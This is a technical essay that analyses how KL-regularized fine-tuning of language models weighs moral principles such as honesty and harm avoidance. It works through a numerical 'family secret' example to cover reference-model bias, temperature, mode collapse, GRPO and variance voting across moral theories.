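π_β(G) = π_ref(G) exp(R_G/β) / Z

If ten paraphrases replace A, each with a reference probability of 0.06, their combined probability at β = 1 is still 52.8%, because only their total reference probability matters.

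A softmax without a reference model doesn't have this property. It gives every distinct text a weight of exp(R/β), so ten copies of A get ten times the weight of one. In the example, A's share rises from 16.4% to 66.3% and B's falls from 81.4% to 32.8%, though nothing morally relevant has changed. The maximizing rule picks B with or without the copies.

Economists know this as the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose a traveller values a train and a red bus equally, so the logit rule gives each a probability of one half. If a blue bus that is just as good is added, the rule gives the train only one third. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay) credits the objection to Debreu (1960) and describes an agent who avoids the problem. The agent doesn't know how good each option is and can learn more, but learning takes attention. Its choice probabilities have the same form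 as the softened policy, with a weight for each option in place of π_ref, and it treats options that it knows to be duplicates as a single option.

The reference model provides a way of counting responses, which is an advantage over the plain softmax because almost any advice has countless paraphrases. But only someone who has already decided to randomize needs it, since the maximizing rule doesn't involve counting responses.

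The protection against copies of a response also doesn't extend to copies of a text in the reference model's training data. Suppose the pretraining data had contained twice as many texts giving A's advice, and the reference model's odds of giving A had doubled too. Its probabilities would be 0.75 for A, 0.0625 for B and 0.1875 for C, and the softened policy at β = 1 would give A 69.1% of the time and B only 28.5%.

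In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent chooses the weights to maximize expected payoff net of the cost of information, so an option that is worse than another in every possible state gets a weight of zero. By that standard, with R already known, B would get all the weight in the family secret case. The reference model is frozen during training, so it keeps its 0.6 on A whatever the rewards are.

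A later model of the same type does allow clearly worse outcomes. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025), the agent's choices drift towards whatever is common when options are hard to identify, and it sometimes ends up with a dominated outcome that it did not deliberately choose. That would fairly describe a hurried person who gives A because everyone does, but it doesn't justify giving A under a policy whose training objective already contains the scores that separate A from B.

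### A veto

The softened policy can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model, so π_ref can act as a veto. In practice, language models assign nearly every text some probability, but a very small probability has almost the same effect.

A fourth response, D, advises telling the secret in stages, with consent, and with a doctor present to answer questions. It scores 9 on honesty and 8 on avoiding harm, for a summed reward of 8.6. If the reference model assigns D a probability of one in a billion, the softened policy at β = 1 produces it about once in 84 million conversations. D would become as likely as B only if β fell to about 0.05.

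This veto is a poor moral prohibition because it can block the best response, while the rewards can never rule out a bad response that the reference model can give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the rewards' inability to rule out responses as an advantage, because it keeps a model from collapsing onto a single response. A prohibition can also be deliberate, in which case someone has decided what to forbid and can give a reason. Korbak and colleagues describe how to build one, for example against cursing, by setting the reference probability of each forbidden text to zero and keeping the others in proportion.

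### When every theory agrees

D also allows a test that doesn't depend on the credences. Both principles rank D above B, by 9 to 8 on honesty and by 8 to 7 on avoiding harm. D therefore has higher expected choiceworthiness than B whatever credences a person has in the two principles, so moral uncertainty gives no reason to choose B when D is available.

In general, suppose every theory ranks y' above y. The softened policy still gives y more often than y' whenever

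π_ref(y) / π_ref(y') > exp((R(y') − R(y)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives D a probability of 0.01, taken from C. B's reference probability is then ten times D's. D leads B by 1.0, so at β = 1 the right-hand side is e, or 2.72, and the softened policy favours B over D. It gives A 47.3% of the time, B 39.0%, D 10.6% and C 3.1%. Halving β raises the right-hand side to 7.39, which is still less than ten. D overtakes B only when β is below 0.43.

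If the model gave D whenever it would have given B, its average score would rise by 0.39 on honesty and 0.39 on avoiding harm. The softened policy therefore ranks below this other lottery on both principles. It ranks higher only on likelihood, because D is 2.30 nats less likely than B.

The softened policy can favour a response that every theory ranks below another because it weighs the reference model against all the theories at once. Randomness alone does not cause this. A rule that draws one theory at random, in proportion to its credence, and gives the response that theory ranks highest would give A or C and never B.

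### How much the reference decides in practice

How often this matters depends on how large the reward differences are relative to β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) studies the same odds between two responses and finds the β at which the preference flips. In its simulation, one response has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The formula gives a flip at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The same calculation for A and B gives 1.6/log 6 = 0.89, which is why A is still ahead at β = 1.

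When the rewards differ and β is very small, the reference model has little influence. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value of β, and at that value a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds by more than 10^43.

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that the reference model alone determines the odds between them. Those odds stay the same as before training, and lowering β doesn't change them. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model producing a single answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which was more likely before training. Since the formula predicts unchanged odds, the training process probably amplified the initial bias toward 1.

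If two responses are exactly tied, the reference model's influence on the choice does no moral harm by the maximizing rule. It can do harm in a near-tie if the reference model gives one response a much higher probability than the other. A response that is k times as likely as another under π_ref can be worse by up to β log k and still be more likely under the trained policy. At β = 1, that is 1.8 points for k = 6 and 6.9 points for k = 1,000.

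GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to choose a threshold for good responses and add a bonus to the less likely ones above it, just large enough to cancel the reference model's preference among them. With a threshold of 7.5, B and D would become equally probable. This would remove B's advantage under the reference model, but also D's advantage in reward, so the model would still give B, the worse response, in half the cases where it gave either one.

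All of this treats the rewards as independent of the reference model, but often they aren't. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues found that the ten leading reward models they tested shared leanings with their base models. When scoring answers for the greatest thing ever, one built on Gemma rated variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama, by the same developer with the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". When the team trained its own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and a gap was still plain in another group's models after more than 630,000.

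The preference data can add to the problem. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators tend to favour responses that base models find likely, even when the responses are equally correct. Suppose this adds α log π_ref(y) to the summed reward, with α measuring the strength of the bias. The softened policy becomes

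π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R is the summed reward without the bias. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, A's probability rises from 52.8% to 72.2% and B's falls from 43.6% to 24.3%. Lowering β no longer removes the reference model's influence, because the exponent on π_ref grows as β shrinks. If α is above 0.89, A has the highest biased reward, and even a policy that always picked the top-scoring response would give A.

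## Two ways of taking the temperature to zero

At β = 1 the softened policy gives B, the best response, in fewer than half of conversations. Lowering the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but training and text generation each have a temperature, and in the example the response depends on which one is lowered. Training with β closer and closer to zero leads to a model that always gives B, while training at β = 1 and then lowering the sampling temperature T to zero leads to a model that always gives A.

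### Lowering β

The odds of any response y against B are

π_β(y) / π_β(B) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(B)] × exp(−[7.6 − R(y)] / β)

For A and C the gap 7.6 − R(y) is positive, so as β shrinks the exponential outweighs any advantage y has over B under the reference model. At β = 0.25 the policy gives B 99.0% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it gives A about once in 1.5 million conversations. In the limit it always gives B, as the maximizing rule requires.

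The reference model has to be able to produce the best response. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. An agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 for exactly one half and nothing for any other number. A uniform reference policy picks exactly one half with probability zero, so the agent's expected reward stays at zero as β falls. This is rarely the obstacle with language models.

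Now suppose B comes in two versions that both score 7.6. One suggests starting with a letter and the other with a conversation, and their reference probabilities are 0.07 and 0.03. Tied responses keep their reference odds at every β, so in the limit the policy gives the first version 70% of the time and the second 30%. In general, the limit is the reference model restricted to the responses tied for the highest score, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

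Dymetman works this out for binary rewards, where a verifier gives each response a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. Any policy that gives only correct responses earns the full reward, so the reward alone can't choose among them. He calls the restricted reference model the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to π_ref of all these policies. The proof takes one line. For any policy q that gives only correct responses,

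KL(q || π_ref) = KL(q || filtered model) + log(1/π_ref(correct responses))

The last term is the same for every such q, and the term before it is zero only for the filtered model. His limit theorem shows that the softened policy approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero, and an appendix extends this to any bounded reward that reaches its maximum.

He illustrates the theorem with five responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct, so the filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The softened policy still gives an incorrect response 26.9% of the time at β = 1, but only 0.7% of the time at β = 0.2.

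The filtered model and a policy that always gives the first response both earn a reward of 1, so they tie at J = 1 when β is exactly zero. When β is above zero, the penalty is 0.69β for the filtered model and 2.30β for the other policy, so the filtered model leads by 1.61β. This lead shrinks towards zero as β does but stays positive. Dymetman argues that the policies must be compared before taking the limit, because taking the limit first removes the difference in penalties that breaks the tie. Training with β set to zero therefore differs from training with a β that approaches zero.

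The maximizing rule is indifferent among tied options, so breaking ties in the reference model's proportions doesn't violate it. But the tie-breaking applies to whole courses of action. Jhaveri and colleagues show that in finite problems with several steps, the limit is the optimal policy closest to the reference overall. In one of their examples, two actions are equally good and the reference gives them equal probability. The limiting policy still always chooses the same one, because that action allows more varied behavior across the whole task.

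Exact ties are also rare when reward models give real-valued scores, so the strict limit is usually a single text. This is fine under the maximizing rule. At β = 0.001, if a wording of B scores 0.01 less than the best wording, its odds relative to the best wording fall to less than 0.005% of their original value. If differences this small are errors in the reward models, a low β magnifies the errors too.

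### Lowering T

Suppose instead that training is over, with β fixed, and an operator lowers the sampling temperature. For an answer treated as a single draw, the earlier formula for sampling at temperature T makes the probability of y proportional to

exp([R(y) + β log π_ref(y)] / (βT))

As T goes to zero, this policy concentrates on the response with the highest R + β log π_ref. Someone who counted likelihood under the reference policy as an additional moral theory would choose the same response. At β = 1 that response is A, which scores 5.49 to B's 5.30.

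| Setting | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, T = 1 | 52.8% | 43.6% | 3.6% | 6.63 |
| β = 1, T = 0.5 | 59.3% | 40.4% | 0.3% | 6.64 |
| β = 1, T = 0.1 | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 6.21 |
| β = 1, T → 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 |
| β = 0.5, T = 1 | 19.6% | 80.2% | 0.2% | 7.28 |
| β = 0.5, T → 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.60 |

Expected choiceworthiness rises very slightly at first, because C almost disappears, and then falls to 6.00. The random policy gave B 43.6% of the time, so a dissatisfied user could ask again and might get it. At T → 0 she gets A, the wrong choice, however often she asks.

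Lowering T helps when β is below about 0.89, the threshold at which B overtakes A. At β = 0.5, it raises B from 80.2% to 100% and removes the shortfall. Lowering T makes the model choose the response that is already most likely, so the model follows the maximizing rule only if training has made the best response the most likely one. If several responses tie for best, the model picks the most likely of them instead of keeping the reference model's proportions, though the rule permits either.

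### One token at a time

Real text generators apply T to each token in turn. Greedy decoding, the usual way of setting T to zero, picks the most probable next token at every step. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that lowering T token by token is the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole responses.

A two-token version of the family secret case shows how much they can differ. The first token determines the advice, and the second determines the wording. A has one wording, while B has ten equally good ones, each with probability 0.01 under the reference model. At β = 0.5, the softened policy gives A 19.6% of the time and B 80.2%, or 8.0% for each wording of B.

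Sharpening whole responses at T = 0.25 gives A 78.2% of the probability and all the wordings of B together 21.8%. Applying T = 0.25 to each token instead gives B 99.6%. As T goes to zero, sharpening whole responses always produces A, while token-by-token sharpening becomes greedy decoding and always produces B. B is the most probable advice, but its probability is split among ten wordings, so A is the most probable text. A single wording of B can overtake A only if β is below 1.6/log 60, or about 0.39.

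The difference comes from rescaling. After B's opening token, each of the ten wordings has a probability of 0.1. Raising these to the fourth power gives ten values of 0.0001, which add up to 0.001. Rescaling divides each value by that sum, making it 1,000 times larger. A has only one wording, so its probability is not scaled up. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula, in which token-level temperature divides each response's sharpened probability by the product of these sums across its tokens. The two methods agree only if that product is the same for every response. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the gap as a correction for how likely each token's continuations are, and this correction disappears at the last token.

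Greedy decoding happens to pick B here, but it can also miss the best response. Suppose the best response has a probability of 40% and an opening token of its own, while two worse responses, with probabilities of 36% and 24%, share an opening token. Greedy decoding picks the shared token, which has a probability of 60%, and ends with the 36% response.

Karan and Du have a good reason to prefer sharpening whole responses. On several maths, coding and science benchmarks, sharpening a base model this way improved results nearly as much as reinforcement learning did. But the method uses no reward, so it can only help where a model's probabilities already track quality. In the family secret case, the reference model gives A the highest probability. Sharpening whole responses also requires a special algorithm, such as the one in *Power-SMC* (2026), which reweights partial responses as it generates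 them. An operator who only lowers T gets the token-level version.

### Why trained models miss the limit

If lowering T is unreliable, lowering β looks like the better way to get B. But models trained at low β tend to give far fewer different responses than the filtered model would, and researchers disagree about why. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the direction of the KL divergence that standard training implicitly minimizes, which favours concentrating on one good solution. GX-Chen and colleagues instead blame the training target. With a low β and unequal rewards, the ideal policy itself puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so a model can collapse because training succeeded. This seems right where rewards differ, but it can't explain collapse among responses with exactly equal rewards and about equal probability under the reference model, because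 the ideal policy keeps all of them.

Dymetman's explanation covers that case. A neural network can easily memorize one correct response, since it only has to make one token likely at each step. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to get the probabilities right at every branching point, and some networks can't represent the filtered model at all. Training then yields only the best policy it can reach.

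His five-response example shows what "best" means at low β. One policy follows the filtered model 93% of the time and gives incorrect responses the other 7%. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. The first is much closer to the filtered model, but its penalty is only 0.78β smaller. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy's extra 0.05 in reward gives it the higher J.

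He also tested this on a toy language model with three tokens and responses three tokens long. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 possible responses correct. The trained policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it chose the last token without direct access to the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three responses that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six correct responses with a different middle token, which the trained policy rarely produced.

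The collapsed policy in this experiment is acceptable under the maximizing rule. It is nearly always correct, and the rule permits a model to always give the same one of nine equally good answers. Collapse violates the rule only when the model settles on an answer worse than the best available.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a mechanism that might cause this. They consider idealized gradient ascent on the average reward alone, with no KL penalty. If p_i is the current probability of response i and a_i is its reward minus the current average, then

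d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each response's push is proportional to how often the model already gives it. At the start of training on the family secret, the push is 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.264 for A and 0.1 × 2.04 = 0.204 for B, so A's lead over B grows at first, although B is better.

This example contradicts Sinha and colleagues' claim that the response with the largest initial push ends up with all the probability. A has the largest initial push, but its odds against B rise only from 6 to about 6.1. As C's probability shrinks, the average reward rises above 6.0, A's push turns negative, and B ends up with all the probability instead.

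Their argument works better for ties. The two versions of B have reference probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03. If w is a response's weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the equation implies that 1/w falls at the same rate for both versions. The more likely version starts with the smaller 1/w, so its 1/w reaches zero first, in the limit of endless training, and it takes all the probability. Training with no penalty therefore ends with 100% on that version and 0% on the other, whereas the ideal policy at any β above zero keeps the odds at 7 to 3.

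Actual training also works from small samples. If each step draws five responses, the first step has a 59% chance of containing no B, in which case it provides no information about how good B is. A model that settles early on A might rarely sample B again. Li and colleagues have some evidence that early collapse reduces reward as well as variety. On optimization problems with many acceptable solutions but few near-optimal ones, they added a term that keeps probability on several good solutions, and average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%.

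Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the response's current probability, which leads to a policy that gives each response with probability proportional to its reward. This prevents collapse but suits choiceworthiness poorly. With the example's scores, it would give A 34.1%, B 43.2% and C 22.7%, for an average of 6.24, which is worse than the softened policy's average at β = 1. The policy also depends on where the zero point lies, which is arbitrary on an interval scale.

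### The penalty that training applies

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that an estimate can be right on average while its gradient, which training follows, pushes the model in the wrong direction.

The simplest estimate is log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for each sampled response. If the code subtracts it from the reward, training follows the gradient of J, as intended. If the code puts it in the loss and differentiates it directly, its gradient averages to zero, so setting β = 1 amounts to training at β = 0 with extra noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, some such runs behaved like runs without a penalty and others became unstable.

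GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, puts a different estimate in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this amounts to penalizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, at each token. Training was stable, but subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, it improved Qwen2.5-7B's relative performance by about 6% on maths and 19% on science questions outside its training.

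This penalty has a different ideal policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which GRPO settles. Leaving aside the way GRPO rescales rewards, and treating the answer as a single choice, their result becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − [R(y) − E_π[R]] / β)

At β = 1 this gives A 33.9%, B 58.2% and C 8.0%, for an average of 6.77. B is the most likely response, so lowering T would lead to B, whereas under the standard penalty it leads to A. The threshold of 0.89 for β therefore depends on using the standard penalty.

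As β goes to zero, this policy also ends up always giving B, but much more slowly, because the probability of a worse response falls in proportion to β instead of exponentially. At β = 0.1, it gives A in 3.7% of conversations, while the softened policy gives A in about one in 1.5 million.

GRPO also changes the meaning of β, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses it samples for a prompt. Vojnovic and Yun note that, with large samples, this is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates. Because of the division, multiplying every reward for a prompt by ten changes nothing, so GRPO makes the same trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model when the moral stakes are ten times higher.

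## Separate KL coefficients for each principle

So far one β has applied to the whole summed reward. Developers can also train one policy for honesty and another for avoiding harm, each with its own KL coefficient, and then combine them. Or they can train a single policy whose objective contains a separate penalty for each principle. The formulas look similar, but only the first method changes how much each principle counts.

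### Multiplying separately trained policies

Suppose that training on principle i alone, with coefficient β_i, reaches its ideal policy:

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β_i)

One way to combine these policies is to raise each to the power of its credence, multiply them, and rescale. Because the credences add up to 1, the reference model appears exactly once in the product:

Π π_i(y)^(w_i) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Σ (w_i/β_i) r_i(y))

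If every β_i equals the same β, the exponent is R(y)/β and the product is the softened policy π_β, so nothing is lost by training separately. At β = 1, the honesty policy gives B 2.2% of the time and the harm-avoidance policy 1.6%, but their product gives B 43.6%. Each policy assigns a very low probability to the other's most likely response, so multiplying them lowers the probabilities of those two responses much more than that of B, which has a modest probability under both.

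If the coefficients differ, principle i has an effective weight of w_i/β_i instead of w_i. For example, if β_1 = 0.5 for honesty and β_2 = 2 for avoiding harm, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 become weights of 1.2 and 0.2, or 85.7% and 14.3% of the total.

| Response | Sum with credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with weights 1.2 and 0.2 | Probability, both coefficients 1 | Probability, coefficients 0.5 and 2 |
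|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell everything now | 6.0 | 12.0 | 52.8% | 94.2% |
| B: tell it in stages, with consent | 7.6 | 11.0 | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| C: keep silent | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The best response has changed from B to A, and lowering the temperature no longer helps. With a single β, the policy approached the maximizing rule as β went to zero. Here, repeatedly halving both coefficients leaves their ratio at 4, so the policy ends up always giving A. B has the highest weighted sum only if β_2/β_1 is between 0.25 and 2.33.

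*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned the product into a practical method, multi-objective decoding. At each step, the method raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of the user's preference weight for that model, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Users can change the weights without retraining the models. The derivation gives every policy the same β, so each model's exponent equals the weight on its reward.

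The team tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, it achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. When balancing harmlessness against humour, it did worse than retraining on the weighted sum, though retraining takes far more compute.

Shi and colleagues also combined three models that did not share a β, one of which was trained only by imitating examples of code. With roughly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0 on a coding test, below all three of its components (41.7, 27.4 and 26.2). With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, it scored 45.1, above all three. Weights like these are tuned by trial and error and should not be read as credences.

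They prove a bound on the loss in J when the separate policies are imperfect, but it is too loose to be much use when the coefficients are mismatched. If the target is β = 1 and the actual coefficients are 0.5 and 2, the bound is above 7,000, while the true loss is 0.43.

### One objective with several penalties

Now put both penalties into the objective for a single policy:

J(π) = Σ w_i {E_π[r_i] − β_i KL(π || π_ref)} = E_π[R] − (Σ w_i β_i) KL(π || π_ref)

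Both penalties measure the same distance, so they merge into one with coefficient Σ w_i β_i. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. The ideal policy is therefore the ordinary softened policy at β = 1.1, which gives A 55.7%, B 39.8% and C 4.5%. The weights of honesty and avoiding harm are still 0.6 and 0.4, and shrinking both coefficients together moves the policy toward B.

Someone who knows the β_i can reproduce this result with the separately trained policies by changing the exponents. Raising π_i to a power has the same effect on its reward as dividing β_i by that power. Exponents of w_i β_i/1.1, which are 0.27 for honesty and 0.73 for avoiding harm, therefore cancel the difference in coefficients and still add up to 1.

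There is some evidence that this trade works in practice, although it comes from image generators. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) mixes a trained model with its reference, using exponents λ and 1 − λ, to imitate a model trained at β/λ. Across 15 comparisons with models trained at the target coefficient, average scores on a measure of human preference differed by about 0.0004, while the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0014. The imitation worked best for λ between 0 and 1 and deteriorated when λ was well above 1.

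Separate coefficients do matter in a joint objective if each principle has its own reference model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* supplies the exact solution for one reward and several references. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) multiplies the references together, with exponents equal to their shares of the total penalty. Applied here, the exponents are again 0.27 and 0.73:

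π(y) ∝ π_ref,1(y)^0.27 × π_ref,2(y)^0.73 × exp(R(y)/1.1)

The coefficients now affect the weights on the references but not the weights on the theories. Suppose the reference for avoiding harm gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while honesty keeps the original reference. The policy then produces B 81.3% of the time. Honesty has the larger credence, but its reference influences the policy much less because its KL penalty is smaller.

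The product also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under even one reference. This is no longer true if the penalty runs in the opposite direction, from reference to policy, as it effectively does in GRPO. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that the references are then combined by an arithmetic average, so a response needs nonzero probability under only one of them.

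### An exchange rate between theories

In the product of separate policies, the KL coefficients determine how many points of one reward offset a point of another. At β_1 = 0.5, one extra point of honesty multiplies a response's odds under the honesty policy by e². At β_2 = 2, one extra point of harm avoidance multiplies its odds under the harm-avoidance policy by e^0.5. Before weighting by credence, one point of honesty therefore has the same effect as four points of harm avoidance.

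If the two reward models already share a scale, the coefficients should be equal, because unequal ones would weight the principles wrongly. If they don't, equal coefficients are no more neutral than unequal ones, because doubling all the honesty scores doubles honesty's influence unless its coefficient, β_1, doubles too. The scale can't be recovered from the trained policy, which depends on r_i and β_i only through their ratio. If honesty dominates, the reason could be that dishonesty is very bad or that someone chose a low β_1.

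Reward models often have a kind of common unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of fitting rewards to preferences, a gap of 1 means that people prefer one response to the other with odds of e to 1. But that unit measures how much people's judgments agree, so a small point of courtesy on which everyone agrees can produce a larger gap than a serious matter on which people are divided.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory contains a rate for exchanging happiness and virtue, because each assigns no value to one of them.

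Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. On both theories, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, but matching the theories' units at the value of saving one person gives a different exchange rate for each age. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, an exchange rate of 9. For a 64-year-old, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, so the rate is about 17.

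Some philosophers conclude that we should abandon the average. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues from impossibility results that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. He also argues that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty produces pathological results. If he is right, no choice of separate β_i or of a shared β is correct.

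MacAskill and colleagues reply to sceptics that some comparisons between moral theories seem obvious. If two views differ only over whether animals have rights, it is natural to say that killing an animal is much more wrong on the view that grants those rights, and that everything else matters equally on both. This shows at most that some theories are comparable, but that may be enough for two principles that one person already weighs against each other, as most people do with honesty and kindness.

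A precise rate may also be unnecessary. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* proposes imprecise choiceworthiness, in which a theory assigns a range of values without specifying which is right. In the family secret case, B is best for any β_2/β_1 from 0.25 to 2.33, so the rate can vary more than ninefold without changing the answer. A developer who can say only that the two scales are roughly comparable can still rule out A.

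For a purely ordinal theory, which ranks options without specifying how far apart they are, the range of permitted scales is unlimited, so this method rules out very little. But the same paper gives reason to doubt that many such theories are credible. It looks absurd for a theory to rank donating $5,000 to charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but be unable to represent the second gap as larger.

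### Equal KL budgets

Without a common scale for the principles' rewards, a developer might try to be fair by giving each single-principle policy the same divergence from the reference model. This would be easy, because developers already adjust β to hit a target divergence. It amounts to choosing an exchange rate between the rewards, which can be calculated when the divergence is small.

Write λ for 1/β_i. The divergence of π_i from the reference is

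KL(π_i || π_ref) = λ E[r_i] − log Z_i

where the average is under π_i. The derivative of log Z_i with respect to λ is E[r_i], and the derivative of E[r_i] is the variance of r_i under π_i, as for the summed reward. Two terms cancel, which leaves

dKL/dλ = λ Var(r_i)

While the policy is still close to the reference, the variance is close to Var_ref(r_i), its value under π_ref. Adding up from zero then gives

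KL(π_i || π_ref) ≈ λ² Var_ref(r_i)/2 = Var_ref(r_i)/(2β_i²)

If every principle gets the same KL budget κ, then β_i ≈ SD_ref(r_i)/√(2κ), where SD_ref is the standard deviation under the reference model. The effective weight w_i/β_i is then roughly proportional to w_i/SD_ref(r_i), which amounts to dividing each reward by its standard deviation. Multiplying the honesty scores by ten therefore doesn't change the outcome.

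In the family secret case, the standard deviations under the reference model are 4.49 for honesty and 4.61 for avoiding harm. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the two coefficients are within about 10% of each other, and B has the highest weighted sum.

The approximation fails badly with a larger budget. At 0.5 nats, β_1 has to be about 0.45 and β_2 about 4.15, and honesty's effective share rises to 93%. A becomes the best response once the budget reaches about 0.36 nats.

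This happens because the reference model already gives A 60% of the time. Even a policy that always gives A is only 0.51 nats away, so the honesty policy must give A almost every time to use up half a nat. The harm-avoidance policy favours C, which the reference model gives less often, so it reaches the same distance with weaker optimization. An equal budget therefore gives a principle more weight for agreeing with the reference model, which is a poor reason to do so.

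### Variance voting

Moral philosophers have a better-developed version of the same idea. MacAskill and colleagues, drawing on work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, defend variance voting for theories that have interval scales but no common unit. To give equally credible theories "equal say", they divide each theory's choiceworthiness by its standard deviation across options, then take the usual credence-weighted average.

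They offer two arguments that variance is the right quantity to equalize. The first is geometric and treats a theory's scores as coordinates, with one axis per option. A theory that scores all options equally lies on the line where the coordinates are equal and can't affect any decision. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal standard deviations. The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. Under this normalization, if we are completely uncertain about the other credences, a tiny increase in a theory's credence produces the same expected gain for every theory, measured by that theory's own scores.

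Ted Lockhart's older proposal instead equalizes the gap between each theory's best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of someone with 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that puts nearly every act at one of two extremes. If the ranges are equal across all possible options, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She is therefore forbidden to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Equalizing variance reduces the problem, because a theory that puts most options at the extremes has a large variance for its range.

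Variance depends on how one counts options, so the method needs a measure, a rule that assigns each option a share of the option space. Splitting an option in two then splits its measure without changing the variance. An equal KL budget uses the reference model as this measure. That handles paraphrases well, but it makes the exchange rate depend on what was common in the training data.

Ecoffet and Lehman adapted variance voting for agents that act over many steps. They replace theory i's immediate score with Q_i, the expected total choiceworthiness, under that theory, of taking an action and then following the current policy. They compute the variance of Q_i over the available actions, counting each equally, and average it over the situations the agent meets. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the Q_i, where the effective weight of theory i is w_i/σ_i and σ_i is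 the square root of that average.

| Method | Score whose spread is equalized | How options count | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance voting | Choiceworthiness | By a chosen measure | One decision, in the version its defenders prefer |
| Version for sequential agents | Expected future choiceworthiness, Q_i | Equally | Average over those the agent meets |
| Equal KL budget, small | Reward r_i | By reference probability | Average over training prompts, if β_i is fixed |

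Weighting A, B and C equally gives standard deviations of 4.32 for honesty and 4.19 for avoiding harm. Honesty's share is 59%, and B wins by a comfortable margin.

Now suppose C is unavailable, perhaps because the relative has asked a direct question. A scores 2 points higher than B on honesty, and B scores 7 points higher than A on avoiding harm. With only two options, variance voting makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, which makes it equivalent to My Favorite Option. A wins because honesty has the larger credence. Removing C has changed the winner from B to A, even though C would not have been chosen.

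MacAskill and colleagues know that normalizing within a single decision has this consequence, and they tentatively accept it, partly because nobody could calculate a variance over all conceivable options. Averaging over many situations, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, reduces the effect, because removing one option from one situation barely changes σ_i.

### When the stakes really differ

A more basic objection is that more is at stake according to some theories than others, and normalization erases this difference. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They recommend variance voting only for theories that can't be compared, and reject it as an account of how comparable theories compare.

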